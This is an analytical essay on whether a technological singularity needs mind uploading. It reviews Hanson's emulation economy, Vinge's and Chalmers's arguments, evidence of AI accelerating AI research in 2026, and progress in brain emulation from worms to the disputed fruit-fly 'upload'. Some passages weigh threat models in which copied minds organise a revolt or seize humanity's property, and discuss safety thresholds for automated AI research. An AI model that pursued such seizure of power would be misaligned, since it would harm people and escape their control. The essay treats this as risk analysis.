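If uploads were easy to copy, researchers could run experiments that are impossible with people. A psychologist testing a drug has to compare different people, or the same person on different days. With uploads, a team could start two copies from the same saved state, alter one, and see which does better. If they kept the better copy and repeated the process many times, they might eventually get a mind that was strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense.

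This is the least certain of the three advantages because, as Chalmers also points out, a method for copying brains isn't necessarily a method for improving them. Most random changes to a brain would do harm, so the team would create many damaged people. Testing would also be slow. Telling whether a scientist had become more original might take six months of work, which is more than a month of calendar time at five times normal speed. Quicker progress would require knowing which changes make a mind smarter. Hanson expected that knowledge to come late and treated it as one of the things that would end the upload era. His original scenario is therefore mostly about people who are fast and numerous, and it stops at about the point where strongly superhuman minds might appear.

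Selection would change what uploads want even if nobody altered a brain. As wages fell, most people would refuse to be copied for so little, and the population would fill up with copies of the few who accepted. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with unusual or pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay a loan.

Hanson thought attitudes to death would change too. Some uploads would regard the deletion of a recent copy as death, while others would see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. The second group could take profitable risks that the first refused. He expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour whatever values brought a line of copies the highest long-term return on its investments. Leisure would survive only as far as it made people more productive.

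Caplan argued that Hanson hadn't followed this reasoning far enough. Employers would copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. In much of *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts how uploads will live from how people usually behave, and those predictions fail if the uploads come from very unusual people.

### Would uploads be safer than AI?

Some people want uploads to come first because they think it would be safer. An upload would begin with a human's values, whereas AI developers have to train values into a system and can't be sure the training worked. Trusted people could upload themselves and then supervise AI systems, or work out how to make them safe, faster than living researchers could. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research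 Institute discuss one plan for achieving uploading.

If Hanson is right about selection, starting with human values would do little to ensure that later uploads share them. The first upload might be a kind and careful person, but a competitive market would soon favour others. A single well-run project could avoid this by never selling copies and by often restarting its uploads from a trusted saved state. But each restart would erase whatever they had learned since the last one. Safety research takes years, so the project would have to let its uploads change for them to make progress.

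Even an entirely human upload could be dangerous. One reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that enhanced uploads would create an extremely unequal society, and that such societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

Hanson was less worried about this in 1994. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they don't, partly because they would have to wonder who might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. He concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and that banishing them or treating them as property would be unwise. But a million copies of one person could probably organise a revolt much more easily than short people could, because each copy would know a great deal about how the others think. Hanson himself expected some families of copies to be very loyal to one another.

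Caplan calculated that if each generation of uploads had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single calendar year would be about 40 percent. Uploads in *The Age of Em* live through thousands of years in one human year, so around a hundred generations would pass. He didn't expect a seizure, since he thought employers would select for docility. The result depends almost entirely on speed. At five times normal speed, only a fifth of a generation passes each year, and the chance drops to about 0.1 percent. Slow, expensive uploads would be much less dangerous but also much less useful as guardians.

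The objection that emulation research would first help AI developers also applies here. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that a team that can't measure how part of the brain works will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning. The result might behave like a person for half a minute and then become increasingly strange, and its abilities would come from a method that any AI company could use.

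djbinder tried to work out how large this effect would be for a $100 million investment in emulation. The central estimate is that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress, and that the investment would equal about 7 percent of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent, so AGI would arrive less than a day sooner for every year that remains until it is built. If it is ten years away, that adds up to about eight days. This is reassuring about small grants, but $100 million won't produce a human upload. The post is about research that gets most of the way to one, which would cost far more and reveal far more about how brains learn.

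Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, agreed in the comments with the post's main point but defended one part of the work, mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a map of the whole brain would add little to what smaller studies have already measured about this. The same map could help researchers understand the innate drives behind feelings such as loneliness and compassion, which might show how to build an AI with decent motives. These drives depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons, and he estimates that scientists carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. His argument supports brain mapping as a way to make AI safer, but it doesn't require uploading anyone.

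Another commenter defended emulation because people could check their progress. A team could emulate a fly, then a mouse, then a small primate, and compare each emulation with the living animal before trying a human. This is an advantage over training an AI, which has no original to check its motives against. But an accurate emulation of a mouse would show only that the method works on mice. It wouldn't show what a particular person would do with a thousand copies of themselves and a great deal of power.

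djbinder concludes that the safety case is weak, mainly because uploads will probably arrive after AGI. Even with a superintelligent AI to help, growing the neurons for experiments, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would probably take about a year or longer. By then AI systems would be far cheaper than uploads, and their developers would have spent much more effort on testing them than anyone could spend on testing an uploaded person. Researchers who want to learn about human values can also ask living people.

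Uploads might still help if governments agreed to ban further AI development at a dangerous point and the ban held until the uploads were ready. Suppose the ban has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, uploads take *T* months to build, and money spent now makes them ready *d* months sooner. The money helps only if the ban would have collapsed during those *d* months. The chance of that is roughly *d* × *h* × e^(−*hT*), which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*. djbinder estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months out of 12, which gives at most a 0.9 percent chance that the money helps.

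Because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, djbinder lowers this to 0.3 percent. There is perhaps a 1 percent chance that such a ban exists and that uploads would be useful during it, in which case having them in time might cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplied together, these figures imply that a billion dollars would reduce the risk by about 0.003 percentage points. The last two inputs are little more than guesses, and someone who thought a ban ten times more likely would get a result ten times as large.

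This calculation is about whether to pay for emulation research in a world where AI is ahead. If uploads did come first, their high cost would help with safety. For some years there would be only a handful, running not much faster than ordinary people, so governments would have time to make rules about copying before competition began to favor the people most willing to be copied.

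## Routes to a singularity that need no uploading

Cheap, fast uploads might be enough to start a singularity, but uploading is necessary only if every other route fails. People who predict a singularity have usually had another route in mind.

### Four routes from 1993

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- AI: developers build computers that are "awake" and smarter than people.
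- Networks: a large computer network and its users together "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- Interfaces: people work so closely with computers that it becomes reasonable to call the users superhuman.
- Biology: scientists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge's list does not include copying a brain. Someone could count an upload as AI, since it would be a kind of awake computer, but Vinge doesn't suggest this. He cited at least one book that describes uploading, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), for its estimates of computing power.

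He took the variety of routes as one more reason to expect a singularity. If each of the four had a 30 percent chance of working, and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 76 percent. They aren't independent, since by his own account AI, networks and interfaces all depend largely on better hardware. Still, anyone who thinks uploading is necessary has to expect all four to fail.

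Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than the AI projects people usually picture, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Engineers could add to that mind without first working out what it is. He counted any improvement in people's access to information as amplification, and guessed that a person with a PhD and a good 1993 workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

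His research suggestions included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and decision-support software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it. He thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would greatly help some stroke patients. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. He also proposed connecting simulated neural structures to the developing brains of animal embryos. He thought the Internet was moving faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the singularity first.

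Amplifying human intelligence may be easier at first than building superior machines, but the history of chess suggests that it may not stay ahead of them. Organisers held tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. Chalmers expects something similar for intelligence in general. He agrees that people with enhanced brains might find further enhancements and so start an intelligence explosion, but he notes that biological tissue is slow and that the brain's design may impose other limits. He therefore suspects that enhancing a biological brain would be "at best a first stage".

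### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers sets out the case for an intelligence explosion as a formal argument, so that opponents can see exactly which step they have to deny. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

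1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. In this argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. If governments successfully banned AI research, there would be no superintelligence, but the argument could still be sound. Chalmers uses "intelligence" to mean what a system can do, so Searle's doubts about whether programs understand anything don't affect the conclusion.

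### Emulation as a proof of possibility

Chalmers uses brain emulation to support the premise that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be AI. Anyone who accepts all three claims has to accept that human-level machine intelligence is possible. Penrose's objection applies only to conventional computers, and Chalmers replies that a machine in his sense doesn't have to be a conventional computer.

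Emulation could prove that machine intelligence is possible even if nobody ever builds an emulation, so this argument doesn't predict that emulation will come first. Similarly, a visitor lost in a hedge maze in which every hedge joins the outer wall can eventually get out by keeping one hand on the hedge and walking. This proves that there is a way out, but the method is slow, and the first visitor to leave the maze probably won't have used it.

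Chalmers says that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He lists four candidates: emulating a brain, evolving a population of programs through variation and selection, writing a program directly, and machine learning, in which developers create an initial system and a learning algorithm and expose the system to a suitable environment. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the other three, including machine learning, which has since produced large language models.

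He has a second argument for the same premise that doesn't mention emulation. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could answer that evolution was enormously lucky, or that its history was too complicated to repeat. But the premise needs only one of the two arguments to work, so someone could drop emulation from the case for a singularity.

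The way people have made forecasts has probably also contributed to the confusion between possibility and prediction. Chalmers notes that some estimates of when AI will arrive, including Kurzweil's, depend on estimates of when people will be able to emulate a whole brain. If engineers were certain to emulate a brain by 2060, human-level AI would arrive by 2060 at the latest, but another method might produce it in 2030. A reader who sees only the date could easily conclude that AI has to wait for emulation.

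### Methods that can be extended

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as he points out, having better sex doesn't lead to much more intelligent children.

Machine learning is a much better candidate. Developers who had trained a system to human-level intelligence could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and would probably soon have a system more intelligent than any human.

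Emulation looks more like reproduction. A better recording of a pianist doesn't improve her playing, and beyond a certain point a better emulation would only be a more faithful copy of the same person. Chalmers concludes that emulation alone wouldn't produce AI+ and that "some other path" would have to supplement it. Uploads might help people find that path by doing research on fast hardware or by revealing how the brain works. Researchers might also alter the uploads themselves.

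If Chalmers is right, machine learning could in principle lead to a singularity without uploading, but uploading would also need some further method for making minds smarter.

The last premise, from AI+ to superintelligence, restates Good's loop as a proof by induction. People create the first AI+. Because it is more intelligent than they are, it can design a more intelligent system than they could, and the same holds for each later generation. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers says the argument depends mainly on the proportionality thesis, his name for the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

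Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. Chalmers answers that the argument also works for a narrower ability, as long as a system that has more of it can create systems with more still. One of his examples is programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can do the same in turn, programming ability will take off. Whether other abilities take off too depends on how closely they correlate with it. Scientific reasoning might well improve along with programming, but wisdom might not.

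He adds that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, provided it could improve itself or design better ones. In 2010 he thought this possibility deserved only a brief mention. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, and said that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### AI research with AI help in 2026

Vinge wrote that if no singularity was coming, people should expect computer hardware to stop improving much in the early 2000s, because the design work would become too complicated and nobody would manage to automate it. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a large share of the work of designing new AI systems.

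The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent eleven weeks on the study. The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, staffing and computing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have improved its models only 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

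The doubling is far from certain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, whereas a researcher often has to decide which question is worth asking. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

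Anthropic seems to regard a large speed-up as close. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more reserved. It considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of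 catastrophe.

Google's published evidence points to a smaller effect. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models, a less dramatic process than Good's loop. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. AI writes more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still need repeated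 guidance or contributions from a person.

Google's two statements could both be true, though they sound contradictory. "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of making a better model. Suppose writing code takes up a fifth of the time in that process and AI makes it five times faster. The whole process still takes 84 percent as long as before. A manager might call the faster coding a major gain, while an evaluator looking for a break in the long-term trend might not notice it. The trend can also stay steady while AI helps a lot, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and progress would otherwise have slowed.

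Both statements also came from people with incentives that could have biased them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so the head of its AI lab has an interest in sounding confident. In October Google was assessing the dangers of its own model, and a large speed-up would have made the model look more dangerous. Kavukcuoglu could cite the release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but a lab can release several versions of what is mostly one advance.

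Even on the cautious reading, the claim that a singularity needs uploads has lost its main support. The best reason to believe it was that only a human mind, or a copy of one, could do the research that leads to better minds. AI now does part of that research at leading labs, although nobody has uploaded a human mind.

Someone could still argue that uploading is necessary because AI research depends on people. If AI could never manage without human guidance, research could go no faster than the people guiding it, and fast uploads would remove that limit. But uploads would be necessary only if no AI could be trained to give the same guidance. According to The News International, the share of Google's code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 to 91 percent between April and September 2026. That figure measures coding, not judgement, but it hardly suggests that AI's part in the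 work has reached a fixed limit. For now, people with ordinary brains provide the guidance, so AI research in 2026 looks rather like a combination of Vinge's interface and AI routes.

A singularity has not happened yet. Doubling the pace of research is a large change, but people can still follow what the labs are doing and take part in most of it, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion they could do neither.

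### How soon the forecasters expect advanced AI

METR's assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast, made the most striking change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the group's timelines "have shrunk dramatically" and that it now thinks AI able to take over AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027. He expects AI that could automate all white-collar work to follow quickly, because people could use the first system to build better ones.

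Mowshowitz is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a serious possibility.

Other people's dates vary widely. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Hanson's median date for human-level AI, about 2150, is more than a century later, though he gave it well before METR's study. Much of the disagreement is probably over whether AI's help with research will keep compounding.

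The AI Futures Project's dates put advanced AI nearly two decades before the mid-2040s, djbinder's earliest date for a human upload. Hanson's later date would leave plenty of time for uploads to come first, which would make his scenario more plausible. Uploads still wouldn't be necessary, because AI that arrives late could still start a singularity.

### Diminishing returns

The most optimistic calculation about self-improvement comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. It assumes that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one year, then six months, then three months. These intervals add up to four years, even with infinitely many doublings. Physical limits would stop the process, but perhaps only after computers had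 become enormously faster.

The weak point is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In many fields the easy discoveries come early. If each new generation of AI makes research *s* times faster, but the next takes *d* times as much research, the time between generations changes by a factor of *d*/*s*.

Suppose the first generation takes a year and *s* is 1.5. If *d* is 1.2, the next generation takes 0.8 years and the one after that 0.64, and the whole series takes five years. If *d* is 1.8, the next two generations take 1.2 and 1.44 years, and progress slows even though research keeps getting faster. So AI could take over more and more of the research without causing an explosion.

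Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. In his example, each gain is half the one before, as when Yudkowsky's *k* is 0.5. A first increase of 10 percent then leads to a total increase of only about 21 percent. People who follow the technology closely still worry about diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) was sceptical of recursive self-improvement in September, several weeks before METR published its findings.

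Chalmers himself gives two replies. The first is that fairly small differences in ability among humans can have very large effects on what they design. He notes that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This example is suggestive but not strong, since Turing built on the work of many other people and happened to live when the idea was within reach. The second, better reply is that even if intelligence soon stops rising, a modest increase combined with a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an explosion. Slow experiments would limit those effects, as they would for uploads.

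METR's findings are a more direct reply. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, and AI is the main reason, then AI's help has recently grown faster than the difficulty of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica describes the finding more narrowly, saying METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent it over the next year.

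That is evidence against the objection, but it covers a short period at one company. A lab might also be able to go from very little help to a great deal only once. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but the sceptics doubt that it will. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, so outsiders may struggle to tell when progress begins to slow.

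Even if the sceptics are right about diminishing returns, that wouldn't make uploading necessary, because an uploaded scientist trying to design a better mind would face the same hard problems as an AI system.

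## How far brain emulation has come

As of late 2026, nobody has emulated the whole brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fruit fly, and simulations based on those maps can crawl, feed and groom, but even the best still can't learn.

### What an emulation needs

A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. An emulation also needs the properties of each cell and connection, such as how much input makes a neuron fire and whether a synapse excites or quiets the next neuron, and the rules by which connections strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, adds hormones and some cells other than neurons to these requirements. He says no existing model includes them all.

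The map comes from dead tissue, while the properties come mostly from recordings of living brains. These recordings are still very incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. The best results cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. By Schons's figures, a full recording of a mouse brain would need 14 billion measurements a second, and a human brain 17 trillion.

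Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last. Microscopes can scan dead tissue bit by bit, but a recording has to reach every cell of a living brain at the same time. For mammals, scientists will therefore have to work out what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Researchers know even less about how connections change over days.

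| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten, from different worms | Whole nervous system; crawls |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete brains of both sexes | Whole brain; some feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | Some eye and swimming reflexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | A patch of visual cortex |
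| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simple neurons with mostly guessed wiring |

### The worm

Scientists published the first wiring map of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. They spent 15 years on it and had to combine images from five animals. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 junctions through which current passes directly. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a map isn't enough. Computing power isn't the obstacle either, because a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

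In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 small proteins that can carry signals this way.

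Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm as proof that the field is stuck. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. As it crawls, its head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, and current software can't keep track of the neurons. This is a fair explanation of the missing data, but without that data, nobody has yet shown that the method works on even the simplest brain.

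OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulates the worm from the ion channels in its cells up to its muscles. Researchers have measured few of these channels directly, so the project filled many gaps with values from other species. Its model can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds feedback from the body. What the simulated worm senses affects its neurons, which move the body and so change what it senses next. It crawls in a realistic zigzag.

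In *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, djbinder calls BAAIWorm the most advanced simulation of a whole organism, but points out that its connection strengths never change and that it doesn't represent any particular worm. BAAIWorm can't learn, as a living worm can, to seek out a smell it has encountered together with food.

### The fruit fly

A complete map of the fly brain has existed only since October 2024. The critical essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* counts 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in it. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced a newer map in September that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the new map's total at 166,700 neurons.

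In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the earlier map to simulate the whole brain with very simple neurons, called leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one has a voltage *V* that follows roughly

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + *input*

where *V*₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how quickly the neuron returns to it. When *V* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The map determines which neurons receive the signal and how strongly.

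The researchers activated the taste neurons that respond to sugar, and the activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding. Schons reports that the firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that wiring alone explains a lot about some short reflexes. But the team had silenced most of the virtual brain so it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and the model didn't fly, court or learn.

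### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

On 8 March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to upload people, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared two days later and is much more modest. Eon's engineers had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. It turns that activity into instructions such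 as "walk forward" or "turn", and the body moves for 15 milliseconds before the cycle repeats.

Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, work out how to move the legs. They came with the existing body model, already trained to imitate the way real flies walk, and Eon's engineers changed them only slightly. The engineers also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the body. They admit that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'", since it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing. The account doesn't repeat the 91 percent figure, and Andregg didn't explain how it was measured.

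*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to coordinate its legs, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video.

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington made a similar point with an experiment. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the link between them by trial and error, and that the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, said it was unclear whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network.

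Brunton's experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain, but the fly's wiring may still have influenced what Eon's model did. Shiu's earlier work suggests that the wiring helps link sugar with feeding and dust with grooming, and a randomly wired brain might well mix up these responses. Eon could test this by shuffling the connections and rerunning the scene, but its account describes no such test.

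Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has argued that uploading comes in degrees. But if a few behaviours driven partly by a real wiring map count as a partial upload, Shiu's 2024 model was already one, and the March announcement was less of a breakthrough than it sounded. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* shows that the claim also worried people who work towards brain emulation.

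The new male map should make a better test possible. Because it includes the nerve cord, researchers could replace at least some of the trained controllers with a model of the neurons that control a real fly's legs.

### Zebrafish, mice and people

The young zebrafish may be more useful than the fly, because its brain is transparent enough to record and small enough to map. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. Schons says the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the map in 2026. Researchers would have the wiring of a nearly whole brain and a record of what its neurons did, both from the same animal. They could use most of the recording to set a model's parameters and the rest to check its predictions.

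Researchers have scanned a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though they have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Other teams are working on 10 cubic millimetres, which is only 2 or 3 percent of the mouse brain. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reports a simulation of 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex.

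The largest human map at this level of detail also covers about a cubic millimetre. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

The slow simulation of 86 billion neurons described earlier came from researchers at Fudan University in 2024. They estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI can't show individual cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, when the human average is five to ten times higher. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time. It shows that computers can handle 86 billion very simple neurons, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could copy the man who was scanned.

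### The cost of a map

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Even at that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

Mammals' neurons are also larger and more tangled. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people then correct the places where it has split one cell in two or joined two together. Correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for corrections, and could take 17 years.

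Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. He gives three reasons for the change:

- Expansion microscopy: technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to as much as twenty times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses.
- Protein barcodes: each neuron gets its own combination of coloured labels, which makes it easier to follow.
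- Better tracing software: Google's PATHFINDER cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80.

Schons multiplies the mouse estimate by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for mapping a human brain. djbinder also estimates about $100 billion with electron microscopes, which would need about 190,000 microscope-years, but only about $4 billion with expansion microscopy. The lower figure assumes that engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with the fastest light microscopes, which don't yet produce sharp enough images for this work. Expansion microscopy would also make the tissue hard to handle, because a human brain swollen to twenty times its width would fill nearly ten cubic metres.

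AI is already a practical precondition for mapping a human brain, because checking the map by hand would take too much work. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the map of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. The AI needed is software that traces cells, which is far from AGI.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

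### What researchers expected in 2008 and what they expect now

When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008, the worm was the only animal with a complete wiring map, and researchers could record at most a few thousand neurons at once. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if models of neurons' electrical activity were detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

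Since then, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, the amount of data researchers can record from neurons each second has grown about a hundredfold, and mapping has moved from the worm to the fly. Memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits, although Sandberg and Bostrom expected a computer's speed to be a more serious problem than its memory. The models have been the largest disappointment, because researchers still don't know which biological details an emulation has to include and can't get enough data to set the parameters of even a small brain.

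Schons's dates are close to the earlier estimates. He expects a good emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for a human. Human emulation could therefore arrive anytime from the late 2040s to the end of the century.

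The Allen Institute gives similar dates, but this is hardly independent support, because its investigator Anton Arkhipov wrote the 2025 report with the team Schons led. djbinder's view that human emulation won't come before the mid-2040s also relies largely on Schons. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* quotes an older estimate by Sandberg that gives 2064 as the median year for the technology.

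Schons's date is for the first human emulation, which he expects to be generic, without any one person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. He describes copying a whole identity as a further and more speculative step. Uploading a person in 2048 would therefore require even faster progress than in his optimistic scenario.

### If advanced AI comes first

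All these dates assume that people do most of the research. djbinder expects AGI within twenty years, and so expects advanced AI to do much of the work needed for the first human emulation. That would make AI a precondition for uploading, the reverse of the usual claim.

In one passage djbinder says that emulation "requires AGI", but djbinder also says that it is decades away if AGI never arrives, which means that people could eventually do it without AGI. The rest of the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, so the claim is better understood as a forecast about which technology will come first.

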